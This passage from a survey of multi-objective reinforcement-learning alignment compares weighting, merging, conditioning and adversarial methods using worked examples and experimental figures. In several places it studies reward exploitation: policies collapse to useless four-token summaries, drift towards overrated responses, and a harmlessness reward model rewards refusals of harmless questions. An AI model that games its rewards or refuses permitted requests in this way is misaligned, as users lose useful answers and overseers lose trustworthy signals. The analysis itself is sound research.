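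The study used nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and tasks in mathematics, programming, instruction following, safety and summarization. All the rewards were simple rules, except for one toxicity classifier. In mathematics, for example, a response scored 1 for accuracy if its final answer matched the reference, 1 for clarity if it showed its steps, and 1 for conciseness if it was shorter than the average response so far in the run. Lu and Jiang avoided learned reward models because errors in those models would have added noise.

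The mathematics experiments tested the nine methods and the paper's own correction on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. The problem also occurred at larger scale. With dynamic reward weighting, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67% to 51%, while Qwen3-8B improved on all three objectives.

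Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its accuracy finished at 53.5%, 5.9 percentage points below its peak. With all three objectives at equal weights, accuracy finished at 35.9%, 14.1 points below its peak. Most of the 14.1-point fall therefore came from training on the objectives together.

Interference can occur even when the optimizer works. On a summarization task, equal weights shortened the summaries from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but their faithfulness score rose from 0.16 to 0.79. This is a good trade at equal weights, even though a four-token summary is useless. Different rewards or weights might fix the summaries, but better optimization would not.

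Small changes in the weights can also have a large effect on a run's results. In the instruction-following task, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.45 increased the helpfulness score from 0.72 to 0.95 and reduced the share of instructions followed from 69% to 63%.

### What the covariance explains

The formula introduced earlier ties each objective's change to the covariance between its reward and the combined score. For a weighted sum and objective m, this covariance is

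w_1 Cov(r_m, r_1) + … + w_M Cov(r_m, r_M).

One of these terms is the reward's own variance, which is never negative. An objective falls when negative covariances with the other rewards outweigh this variance.

Suppose a policy gives the half-answer B and the refusal C half the time each, and almost never gives the full answer A. Its helpfulness averages 0.2. At equal weights, C has a combined score of 0.5 and B has 0.4, so training favours C. Helpfulness starts to fall because its covariance with the combined score is −0.01. Yet with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for these weights has a helpfulness of 0.48, which training can reach only if it finds A.

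In the instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness finished slightly below its starting value. But in mathematics the covariance for accuracy was negative on almost no prompts, and accuracy still fell from a peak of 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang explain that the formula describes a single step and does not predict where training ends up.

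On their programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%, which could not have been predicted from the sign of the covariance. The task has two equally weighted rewards, each either 0 or 1. The covariance between two such rewards can never be negative enough to outweigh the variance of either, so the formula never predicts a fall. The formula may have failed because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps on one prompt can do harm on another.

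Lu and Jiang also ask why some models are worse affected than others. They prove that training on the combined score converges under certain conditions and can stall if the model assigns very little probability to the best response. Checking all the conditions on a modern language model would be impractical, so they offer this result mainly as an explanation.

### Raising the weight of a lagging objective

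Lu and Jiang's correction, COVER, measures the covariance between each reward and how strongly training reinforces each response. It keeps a running average of this covariance for every objective. When an average is below a target, COVER multiplies that objective's weight by a factor that grows with the shortfall. It never reduces a weight directly, although an objective's share of the total falls when other weights rise.

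On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a target for accuracy, the averages over three runs were:

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak, in points | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 | 189 |

The covariance for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, so targets of 0.20 and above were never met, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. Much of the gain may simply come from this higher weight. Lu and Jiang tested this in the instruction-following task by fixing the weights at COVER's averages. COVER did better on following instructions and on conciseness than the fixed weights did, but worse on helpfulness, so the timing of its weight changes had some effect but did not produce a clearly better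 model.

Changing the weights during training is also a drawback for a developer who wants to cover the frontier. A run that starts with equal weights and ends with 74% of the weight on accuracy no longer represents the trade-off the developer chose, and runs with different starting weights may end up close together.

COVER has other limits. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 30% to 45%, but higher targets were unreliable. COVER also failed to prevent the collapse to four-token summaries. With learned rewards, it could fail to respond to a fall in true accuracy, because the measured covariance can stay high when a policy moves towards responses that the accuracy model overrates.

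### Combining one expert per objective

An approach that takes less compute is to train one expert for each objective and combine the experts for each weight vector. Lee and colleagues describe three versions. *Rewarded Soups* averages the experts' parameters in proportion to the weights. *Bone Soups* does the same with experts trained on mixtures of the rewards. *Multi-objective decoding* leaves the experts separate and combines their next-token probabilities as they generate a response.

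The decoding rule follows from the closed-form optimum. For objective m, the ideal expert is

π_m(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_m(x, y) / β) / Z_m(x).

Raise each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The weights sum to one, so the powers of π_ref combine into a single π_ref:

π_1(y | x)^(w_1) × … × π_M(y | x)^(w_M) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_w(x, y) / β) / constant.

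After rescaling, this is exactly π_w, the optimal policy for the weighted sum. So a developer with ideal experts could obtain every policy on the penalized frontier without further training. Xiong and Singh's practical method uses the same fact.

The rescaling covers all possible responses, which are far too many to list. Multi-objective decoding instead applies the rule one token at a time. If h is the prompt and the response so far, it chooses the next token t with probability proportional to

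π_1(t | h)^(w_1) × … × π_M(t | h)^(w_M).

The exact probability contains another factor:

C(h, t) = sum over all continuations c of π_1(c | h, t)^(w_1) × … × π_M(c | h, t)^(w_M).

This factor is 1 if the experts would continue the same way after t, and close to 0 if they would continue completely differently. Without it, decoding gives too much probability to tokens that lead the experts to disagree.

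For example, the half-answer B could be replaced with a much better compromise, F, at (0.9, 0.9). With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the helpfulness expert produces A 73% of the time and F 27%, and the harmlessness expert produces C 73% and F 27%. Combining whole responses at equal weights produces F 96% of the time. If A and C begin with the same word, as "I can help" and "I can't help" do, and F begins with another, both experts produce the shared first word 73% of the time, so token-by-token decoding does too. After that word, A and C are equally likely. F appears only 27% of the time, and the average rewards are (0.61, 0.61), compared with (0.89, 0.89) when whole responses are combined.

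Decoding also requires every expert to process every token. Averaging the experts' parameters avoids this computation but adds another approximation. If the scores a network assigns to possible next tokens were linear in its parameters, averaging parameters would average those scores, as the token-by-token rule does. Networks are not linear in their parameters, so the average is more reliable when the experts have stayed close to a shared starting model.

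Simple averaging often does badly in experiments. Jiang and colleagues' averaged adapters had a far lower hypervolume than separate runs. On Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues found that the frontier from separate weighted-sum runs completely dominated that of Rewarded Soups. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an equal mixture of two Llama-3.1-8B experts. The mixture's reward-model scores were worse than one expert's on both objectives, at −0.68 versus −0.35 for helpfulness and −0.09 versus 1.12 for harmlessness.

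Bone Soups starts from experts closer to the desired compromises. For two objectives, it might train one expert at weights (0.8, 0.2) and the other at (0.2, 0.8), then correct for this when it merges them. For the training weights to average to the user's weights, a weight of 0.6 on the first objective requires two thirds of the first expert and one third of the second. A weight of 1 requires 1.33 times the first minus 0.33 times the second, which extrapolates beyond both. With ideal experts and exact multiplication, training on mixtures would make no difference, so any advantage comes from reducing approximation error.

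The experts learn the errors in their reward models, and every combination of the experts inherits them. Testing the experts individually may not reveal the problem. In the last section's example, the reward models overrated a bad response, D, on both objectives. Each single-objective expert produces D only 12% of the time, because it usually produces a response that is excellent on its own objective. Multiplying the two experts' probabilities at equal weights produces D 89% of the time. An expert trained at (0.8, 0.2) produces D 49% of the time, so Bone Soups would make this error easier to notice before merging.

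### Training policies jointly for hypervolume

All these methods train each policy without regard to where the others lie. HaM, which Mukherjee and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains K policies together to increase their combined hypervolume. They describe it as the first alignment method to produce a set of trade-offs without requiring weights.

The coordinates of this hypervolume are not average rewards. HaM starts from stored responses with learned rewards between 0 and 1. A policy's value on objective j is the average of

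r_j(x, y) · log π(y | x)

over the stored responses, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy therefore scores well on an objective if it gives high probability to the stored responses with high rewards.

For two policies, HaM calculates the hypervolume from two boxes and their overlap, as in the first section. For more, it alternately adds and subtracts the overlaps of every possible group, which makes 2^K − 1 terms. Five policies need 31 terms and 20 need about a million. With J objectives and n stored responses, the cost per step is of order

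JKn + JK · 2^K.

Mini-batches replace n with the batch size, at the cost of the sampling error described earlier.

The joint objective in effect sets each policy's weights on the individual objectives. Suppose two policies are at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). A small gain δ on the first policy's first objective adds an area of 0.3δ. The same gain on its second objective adds 0.5δ, because the second policy's box already covers the rest of the strip. Training therefore weights the first policy's two objectives 3 to 5, and this ratio changes as the policies move.

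A policy whose box lies strictly inside another's gets no gradient, because improving it slightly doesn't change the total hypervolume. Mukherjee and colleagues expect gradient training to work well because hypervolume has *diminishing returns*, meaning that a new policy adds less when the set is already large. This property gives a guarantee when a developer picks policies one by one from a fixed list, but not when neural networks are trained by gradient, which can leave a dominated policy stuck.

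For larger sets, the paper proposes the random-direction estimate of hypervolume described earlier. With N directions, the error is of order √(2^J / N), so the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but computation grows only linearly with the number of policies. Mukherjee and colleagues did not implement this estimator because their sets were small. Lu and colleagues use an exact algorithm that also avoids the 2^K terms, and its running time for three objectives grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

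Using stored responses has a larger effect on which policies the method can reach. For a given weighted sum, the optimal unrestricted policy gives each response a probability proportional to its frequency in the data times its weighted reward. With A, B and C equally common and all the weight on helpfulness, this policy produces A 71% of the time and B 29%, for average rewards of (0.83, 0.11). The KL-penalized optimum at β = 0.1 has average rewards close to (1, 0). HaM's frontier would therefore be shorter in this example.

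On the other hand, reward errors now affect the policy proportionally rather than exponentially. If the data contain A, B, C and the overrated D equally often, the equal-weight policy produces D 36% of the time, compared with 89% for the KL-penalized optimum. All K policies still share the error because they train on the same scores. The paper's online version adds generated responses that score highly on at least one objective, which favours overrated responses.

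Mukherjee and colleagues tested HaM on OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. HaM's five policies shared one transformer and differed only in their output layers, which kept memory use close to that of one model. They compared HaM with five separately trained weighted-sum models and with Rewards-in-Context, which puts target rewards in the prompt. For harmlessness and humour, HaM's frontier dominated both baselines in all three settings (the small model, the large model, and the small model with online data). For harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated both only on the small model without online data. With all three objectives, it dominated both in two of the three settings. Eight policies gave a clearly better frontier than four.

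Mukherjee and colleagues divided 200 prompts into clusters and plotted a separate point for each policy on each cluster. A single policy can therefore produce several points on the frontier, and some of the apparent trade-offs may reflect differences between prompts.

### Rewarding a gain in hypervolume

Lu and colleagues use hypervolume to guide a single run instead of a set of policies. After each training step, their method scores the current model on validation problems and calculates ΔHV, the hypervolume it adds to the best checkpoints so far. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

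0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV).

The multiplier is 0.5 if the model adds nothing, 0.56 for a gain of 0.04, and close to 2 for very large gains. It applies equally to every objective, so it changes the strength of the update but not the weights.

Lu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with three weight vectors and three reinforcement-learning algorithms. For each run, they averaged the scores of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominated. The method improved accuracy, length and clarity together in four of the nine comparisons, including the one described earlier, and had mixed results in the other five.

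The multiplier should matter little in GRPO, one of the algorithms. Standard GRPO takes the scores of several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which cancels any factor the scores share. If Lu and colleagues used that form, the differences in the GRPO runs are probably due to chance, and differences of similar size with the other algorithms are weak evidence that the multiplier matters.

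Their second method does change the weights. For each objective, it calculates the inner product of that objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients:

I_i = ∇J_i · (∇J_1 + … + ∇J_M).

It multiplies the objective's weight by an exponential of I_i and rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others. Starting from equal weights, the results were:

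| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed and equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.96 |
| GRPO | Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.98 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed and equal | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.85 |
| REINFORCE | Gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.87 |
| RLOO | Fixed and equal | 82.0% | 847 | 0.94 |
| RLOO | Gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 0.98 |

These gains are more consistent than those from the multiplier, although with RLOO a different fixed weight vector reached 83.0% accuracy. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The method takes no preferences from the user, so it can improve a single run but doesn't let a developer choose a particular part of the frontier.

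The benefit also depends on the model. Lu and colleagues report limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter responses were consistently less accurate. In Lu and Jiang's later tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, dynamic reward weighting finished with 36.1% accuracy, almost the same as the 35.9% for fixed equal weights.

The mathematics rewards were rule-based, so these experiments didn't test the effect of reward-model errors. The hypervolume multiplier could reinforce such errors. Suppose the best checkpoints so far are the two ends of the frontier in the example with D, and their learned rewards are (0.97, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.97). A balanced policy dominated by D has learned rewards of (0.77, 0.77). With the reference point at (0, 0), it appears to add 0.45 to the hypervolume, which raises the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.13. Under the true rewards, it adds only about 0.02. In the gradient-based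 method, the same error would affect the weights through the gradients.

### Why balancing gradients gives one point

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) looks for an update that improves every objective. It takes non-negative weights α_i that sum to one and chooses them to make

‖α_1 ∇J_1 + … + α_M ∇J_M‖

as small as possible. If the smallest length is above zero, a small step in the resulting direction improves all the objectives. If it is zero, no direction improves them all, and the algorithm stops.

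Every point on the frontier meets this stopping condition, so where the algorithm stops depends on the starting model and the path of training. Running it again with a different random seed may give a different point, but the developer can't control which one.

GAPO, the method of Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by a power p of its length before solving the same problem as MGDA. Suppose two gradients are at right angles, with lengths 4 and 1. MGDA improves both objectives at the same rate. GAPO improves the first 4 times as fast as the second with p = 1, and 16 times as fast with p = 2. GAPO therefore favors objectives that still have large gradients, but each run returns only one point.

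On Mistral-7B, MGDA scored 7.3 for helpfulness and 5.9 for harmlessness. GAPO scored 7.5 and 7.9 with p = 1, and 7.7 and 6.8 with p = 2. All three are compromises between training on helpfulness alone, which gave 9.5 and −11.8, and training on harmlessness alone, which gave −7.2 and 13.1.

To reach other trade-offs, P-GAPO takes preferences λ_i and moves in the direction

λ_1 ∇J_1 / ‖∇J_1‖ + … + λ_M ∇J_M / ‖∇J_M‖.

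Li and colleagues did four runs, with preferences for helpfulness of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO usually outperformed weighted sums at 0.4 and 0.6, where the preferences were more balanced, but weighted sums were slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8.

With two objectives and exact gradients, the gradients point in opposite directions in the interior of the frontier, and the division in this update gives them equal length. They therefore cancel only if the two preferences are equal. With preferences of 0.6 and 0.4, the policy keeps moving along the frontier until it reaches the best point for the first objective. The intermediate trade-offs depend on when training stops, or on noise in the gradients, which prevents the lengths from being exactly equal.

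If the KL penalty is left out of the gradients, dividing each objective's gradient by its length makes the update independent of the reward's scale, which is arbitrary for a Bradley-Terry reward. But when an objective has almost converged, its gradient may be mostly noise, and the division gives that noisy gradient the same length as the others. All the P-GAPO runs also use the same reward models, so they share any systematic error.

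Tan and colleagues argue that trying to avoid every conflict between objectives can leave training stuck at a poor compromise. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, ignores part of an objective's negative signal when the other objectives gain enough. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with varied preferences, it produced a better frontier than GAPO, Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context. On one dataset, its hypervolume was about 32% higher than Rewards-in-Context's.

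This leniency can be dangerous when a reward model is wrong, and Tan and colleagues warn that noisy or biased reward models can mislead their method. The dangerous response E from the last section has an inflated learned reward of 1.4 for helpfulness and a correct −0.8 for harmlessness. If a policy gives A, B, C and E equally often, E scores 0.7 above average on helpfulness and 0.95 below average on harmlessness. An equal-weight sum gives E a score of −0.125 relative to the average, so training makes it less likely. At one of the better settings in Tan and colleagues' tests, their rule removes almost all of the harmlessness penalty, which raises E's score to 0.35, so training makes it more likely.

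## Training one model to follow any weights

Separate runs and merged experts both require several trained models. A *conditioned model* is a single model that takes the weight vector as an input, so users who want different trade-offs get different behaviour from the same parameters. It has to be trained for the whole range of weights, and the result depends on how often each weight vector appears in training.

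### An average over weights

At each training step, the program draws a prompt and a weight vector w, gives both to the model, and scores the response on every objective. It combines the scores using the same w and updates the model. Over many steps, this maximizes

E_(w ~ p) [w_1 J_1(π_w) + … + w_M J_M(π_w)],

where π_w is the policy the model follows when given w, and p is the distribution of the weights.

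If one model could be optimal for every weight vector at once, the choice of p would hardly matter. Zhong and colleagues prove that, in that case, maximizing this average recovers the frontier for all weight vectors except a set that has probability zero under p.

Real models share most of their parameters across weights and get a limited number of updates. Lee and colleagues show that in this case the average return can rise while returns fall for some weights. Suppose 10% of the sampled weights are difficult and already have the lowest returns. A change to the model raises the return by 0.2 for the other 90% and lowers it by 0.2 for the difficult 10%. The average rises by 0.16, so training favours the change, even though it hurts the users who were already worst off.

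At the extreme, a model might ignore the weights. Its best policy is then the one for the average weight vector, which is the equal-weight policy if p is symmetric. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, every user would get average rewards of (0.48, 0.48).

Partial conditioning also affects the KL penalty. The behaviour that a conditioned model shares across weights is trained on each of M objectives at an average weight of 1/M, whereas a single-objective expert is trained on its objective at full weight. The same β therefore constrains the conditioned model more. Lee and colleagues got better frontiers by dividing β by M, but they also let those runs drift further from the reference policy, which may explain part of the gain.

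Most methods draw weights from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive parameter per objective. With two objectives, three common settings spread the weight on helpfulness very differently:

| Parameters | Within 0.1 of either end | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 13% |
| (1, 1), which is uniform | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 0.2% | 47% |

### Ways to give the model its weights

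**Target scores.** *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts desired scores in the prompt instead of weights. The developer scores stored responses with every reward model, writes each response's scores into its prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the response. The model learns which responses go with which scores, without reinforcement learning. It then generates new responses for ambitious targets. The developer discards those that fall below a threshold on every objective and trains the model on the rest.

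The method must also convert a user's weights into target scores. With N objectives, it sets the target to the maximum score for any objective with a weight of at least 1/N. For weights below 1/N, the target falls in proportion to the weight. With two objectives and weights of (0.8, 0.2), the targets are the maximum on the first and 40% of the way from the minimum to the maximum on the second. With equal weights, both targets are the maximum, which may be impossible to reach together. If the stored data include the overrated response D, whose learned rewards are (0.8, 0.8), D is the closest match to those targets.

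The method standardizes each reward and needs its minimum and maximum. A target based on these extremes is unreliable, because one badly overrated response can set the maximum.

Yang and colleagues report that their method, with two rounds of new responses, took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five separate weighted-sum runs and 623 for Rewarded Soups. It also produced a better frontier than both on Llama-2-7B.

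Panacea, the method of Zhong and colleagues, adds a low-rank matrix to each frozen layer in the form UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal. Eight of the diagonal entries are ordinary learned numbers. The others are the user's weights for the objectives, multiplied by a scale learned separately for each layer. Changing these weights changes how strongly each objective's part of the adapter acts. Replacing the learned scale with a fixed one made the frontier much worse at every value tested.

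Panacea doesn't require known reward ranges, but its weighted sum still depends on the rewards' scales. In one test, its single model produced a better frontier than 11 separately trained models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one trade-off helped with others. The separate runs must also have stopped short of their optima, since no model can beat an optimal one on the weighted sum it was trained to maximize.

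A related approach uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces parameters for another network. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues) uses one to extend direct preference optimization (DPO) to several objectives. DPO trains a policy on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with both probabilities measured against the reference policy.

**Weights in the prompt.** *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which writes the weights into the prompt as text. The method generates two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, and applies the DPO loss.

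Only the order of the two scores affects the label. If the pair is the full answer A and the refusal C, A is preferred at every weight on helpfulness above 0.5, so this pair can't teach the model to behave differently at 0.6 and 0.9. The model has to learn that from differences between prompts. The 0.5 threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. If the harmlessness scores triple, A is preferred only above 0.75. MO-ODPO therefore rescales every reward to roughly between 0 and 1.

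With PaLM 2 models, Gupta and colleagues found the best Dirichlet parameter was 1.0 for helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.7 for summarization. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, lower values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summarization, higher values made the responses cluster around a single trade-off. With suitable values, MO-ODPO's frontier dominated those of most baselines.

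The method doesn't always transfer. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it on LLaMA-2-7B with small adapters, and the frontier stayed collapsed after four epochs. They suspect that the starting model must already be fairly steerable. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) also found that the rewards of MO-ODPO's responses to different weights overlapped heavily. They add a loss that makes a response generated under one weight vector less likely under another. This should separate the trade-offs, but it could also push apart responses that ought to be the same, such as answers to a harmless factual question.

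*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOC, which also puts the weights in the prompt and trains on 11 preset weight vectors. Besides maximizing the weighted sum of rewards, MOC uses the weights as reward targets. It penalizes the squared distance between the average reward vector and the weight vector when that distance exceeds a threshold. With weights of (0.6, 0.4), the penalty pulls the average rewards towards (0.6, 0.4).

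On the straight frontier between A and C, this would give even spacing, because each target lies on the frontier. But the rule works only if the rewards are comparable in size to the weights. That isn't guaranteed with a Bradley-Terry reward, because its zero is arbitrary and its scale depends on how consistent the judges are. The penalty can also discourage improvement. If a policy could reach (0.9, 0.9), the penalty at equal weights would pull it down towards (0.5, 0.5).

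In tests with Llama models, MOC had a hypervolume of 14.2 on humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2 and 9.3. MOC's trade-offs followed the order of the weights perfectly on both pairs. He et al. also found no obvious loss of performance on weights absent from training. The training weights included both ends of the range, so this tested interpolation between familiar weights.

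### Letting an adversary choose the weights

Zhong and colleagues noticed that their model learned harmlessness before helpfulness, and suggested adjusting the sampled weights to the speed of learning. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts them to the model's returns. It replaces the average with

max over θ, min over α of E_(w ~ Dir(α)) [J_w(π_θ)],

where θ is the model's parameters, Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, and J_w is the weighted return under w. The model tries to raise the return, while an adversary moves the distribution towards weights where the return is low. An adversary that picked only the single worst weight vector could jump from one to another, so MAESTRO uses a distribution and keeps its parameters between 0.001 and 100.

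The prompt states the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and describes the objectives. Starting from a uniform distribution, each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts with weights from the current Dirichlet distribution, and score the model's responses.
2. For each objective, replace response j's reward with a soft rank, the average of σ(r_j − r_k) over the other responses k in the batch. Combine the ranks using the response's own weights to get R_j.
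3. Multiply each Dirichlet parameter α_i by exp(−η g_i), where g_i is the average of (R_j − b)(log w_ji − E[log w_i]) and b is the mean of the R_j.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and update the model with PPO on the raw weighted rewards.

The multiplication in step 3 keeps every parameter positive. Suppose the parameters are (1, 1) and three responses with helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have combined ranks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The balanced response did worst, so g_1 and g_2 are both −0.034. With η = 0.1, both parameters rise by 0.34%, which makes later weights slightly more likely to be balanced.

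The soft ranks limit the influence of reward scale but don't remove it. With two responses, a reward difference of 10 gives ranks of almost exactly 1 and 0, while a difference of 0.1 gives 0.525 and 0.475. An objective with very large rewards therefore can't dominate, but one with very small differences still has little influence. The policy update uses the raw rewards, so their scale still affects which trade-off each weight vector selects.

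Ranking responses to different prompts creates another problem, because comparisons don't fix a common zero for scores across prompts. A response can rank highly because its prompt tends to get high scores. The program draws weights independently of prompts, so the effect should average out over many batches, but it makes a single batch of eight noisy. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the max-min objective.

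### How well it worked

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on LLaMA-2-7B with two assistant datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and a Reddit summarization dataset. The five baselines were separate weighted-sum runs, Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea. The table gives averages over five random seeds for every method except the separate weighted-sum runs. "Lowest return" is the smallest weighted return across the weights tested.

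| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Lowest return | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Lowest return | Summary–faithful: hypervolume | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
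| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

The first two pairs use BeaverTails, where MAESTRO led clearly on both measures. Its plotted frontier also matched or exceeded that of the separate runs. On summarization, it tied with Bone Soups on hypervolume and came fourth on lowest return, the quantity its adversary is meant to raise. The two summarization rewards are almost independent, so there is little trade-off for the adversary to exploit. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO collapsed to a single point, and even separate runs spread out only slightly.

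The ablation on HH-RLHF compared the adversary with three fixed distributions. Dirichlet (5, 5) was the best fixed choice on harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst on humour and helpfulness, where it collapsed the frontier. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest margin on harmlessness and helpfulness and a large one on humour and helpfulness. All three fixed distributions were symmetric, whereas the adversary can favour one objective. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether the gain came from changing the distribution during training or from finding a better one that a developer could have fixed from the start.

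Training on BeaverTails took the following time on an A100 GPU:

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Eleven separate runs | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

Each separate run for a single weight vector took about 9.3 hours, and MAESTRO took about as long. The time saved grows with the number of trade-offs a developer wants.

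The trained model also seems to have learned something general about following weights. Lee and colleagues trained it on one pair of objectives, then changed only the prompt to name the other pair. Its trade-offs covered four to five times the range that the starting model reached with the same prompts.

### What a low return means

The adversary picks weights where the model's return is low. The return may be low because the model has trained too little on a difficult trade-off, in which case more training should help, or because the objectives conflict so strongly that no policy could do better. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the optimal policies have a weighted return of 0.48 at equal weights and 1.00 at either end, so an adversary would keep sampling balanced weights even if the model were already optimal there.

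Lee and colleagues report this pattern on BeaverTails, where returns were much higher at the ends than near the centre. They take it as a sign that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts. But on humour and helpfulness, Dirichlet (5, 5) collapsed the frontier by sampling mostly from the centre. MAESTRO may avoid this collapse because it starts from a uniform distribution and moves in small steps.

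Scalarized regret would be a better target. Measuring it requires knowing the best achievable return for the same weights, which a developer could estimate with separate runs for a few settings of the weights.

The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, which can also make the model appear to perform poorly at some weights. Subtracting 2 from every harmlessness score lowers the return from 1.00 to −1.00 when all the weight is on harmlessness, and from 0.48 to −0.52 at equal weights. An adversary using raw returns would then put all the weight on harmlessness, even though no response had changed. Soft ranks prevent this because they depend only on differences between scores, which stay the same when the same number is subtracted from every score.

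Using ranks can't correct a faulty reward model. When D is available, learned returns greatly understate how poorly users with balanced weights fare, so the adversary is much less likely to return to those weights. Even if it did, further training would still favour D.

A reward model can also score a good compromise too low. The adversary would then direct more training to those weights, which would teach the policy to avoid the response that users need. The harmlessness model used for HH-RLHF has this kind of fault. A check with other reward models showed that it rewards refusals of harmless questions.

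### Low return or even spacing

SURF, which chooses weights to space policies evenly along the frontier, can send training to different places from MAESTRO's adversary. In the original three-response example, both favour weights near 0.5, where returns are lowest and the policy changes fastest. Replacing the half-answer B with the better compromise F, at (0.9, 0.9), separates them:

| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted return of the optimal policy | Speed along the frontier |
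|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.97 |

Most users with weights in the middle want F, so one policy serves them nearly as well as several would. SURF would therefore put most of its weights near the ends, where the policy shifts between F and the extreme responses. The adversary would avoid the ends because returns are highest there. SURF's choice gives a developer more distinct options to compare, while the adversary's protects users who want a good response for the weights they state. Lee and colleagues did not include SURF among their baselines.

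Moving a slider in equal steps of weight would produce unevenly spaced trade-offs, even with a perfect conditioned model. A developer could fix this after training by measuring the model's average rewards at many weights and relabelling the slider so that equal steps cover equal distances along the learned frontier. Measuring each weight requires only generating and scoring new responses, whereas with separate models it would require another training run.

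## Checking whether the measured frontier is real

A user who picks a model from a plotted frontier relies on average rewards measured on a finite set of prompts. Those averages can be misleading even if every training run went well.

### Lucky measurements

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good policies, each with a long-run average learned reward of 0.5 for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the rewards of single responses have a standard deviation of 0.4, the error in an average over 64 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.4/√64 = 0.05. The largest of ten independent standard normal errors averages 1.54, so the highest measured helpfulness averages 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.58, and so does the highest measured harmlessness. If all the errors are independent, about three of the ten policies will look undominated, and a plot will show them as a short frontier.

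Keeping only the undominated points inflates the measured hypervolume. With the reference point at (0, 0), the ten policies have a true hypervolume of 0.25, but their measured hypervolume averages 0.33. The bias grows with the number of candidates because the largest error tends to grow too, averaging 2.51 standard deviations among 100 errors. Saving more checkpoints can therefore make a method look better without improving any policy. Scoring all the policies on the same prompts helps, because an easy batch then raises every score instead of favouring one policy.

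Measurement error also distorts the spacing between policies. In this example, two identical policies would appear 0.09 apart on average, so a tight cluster can look like a spread of different trade-offs.

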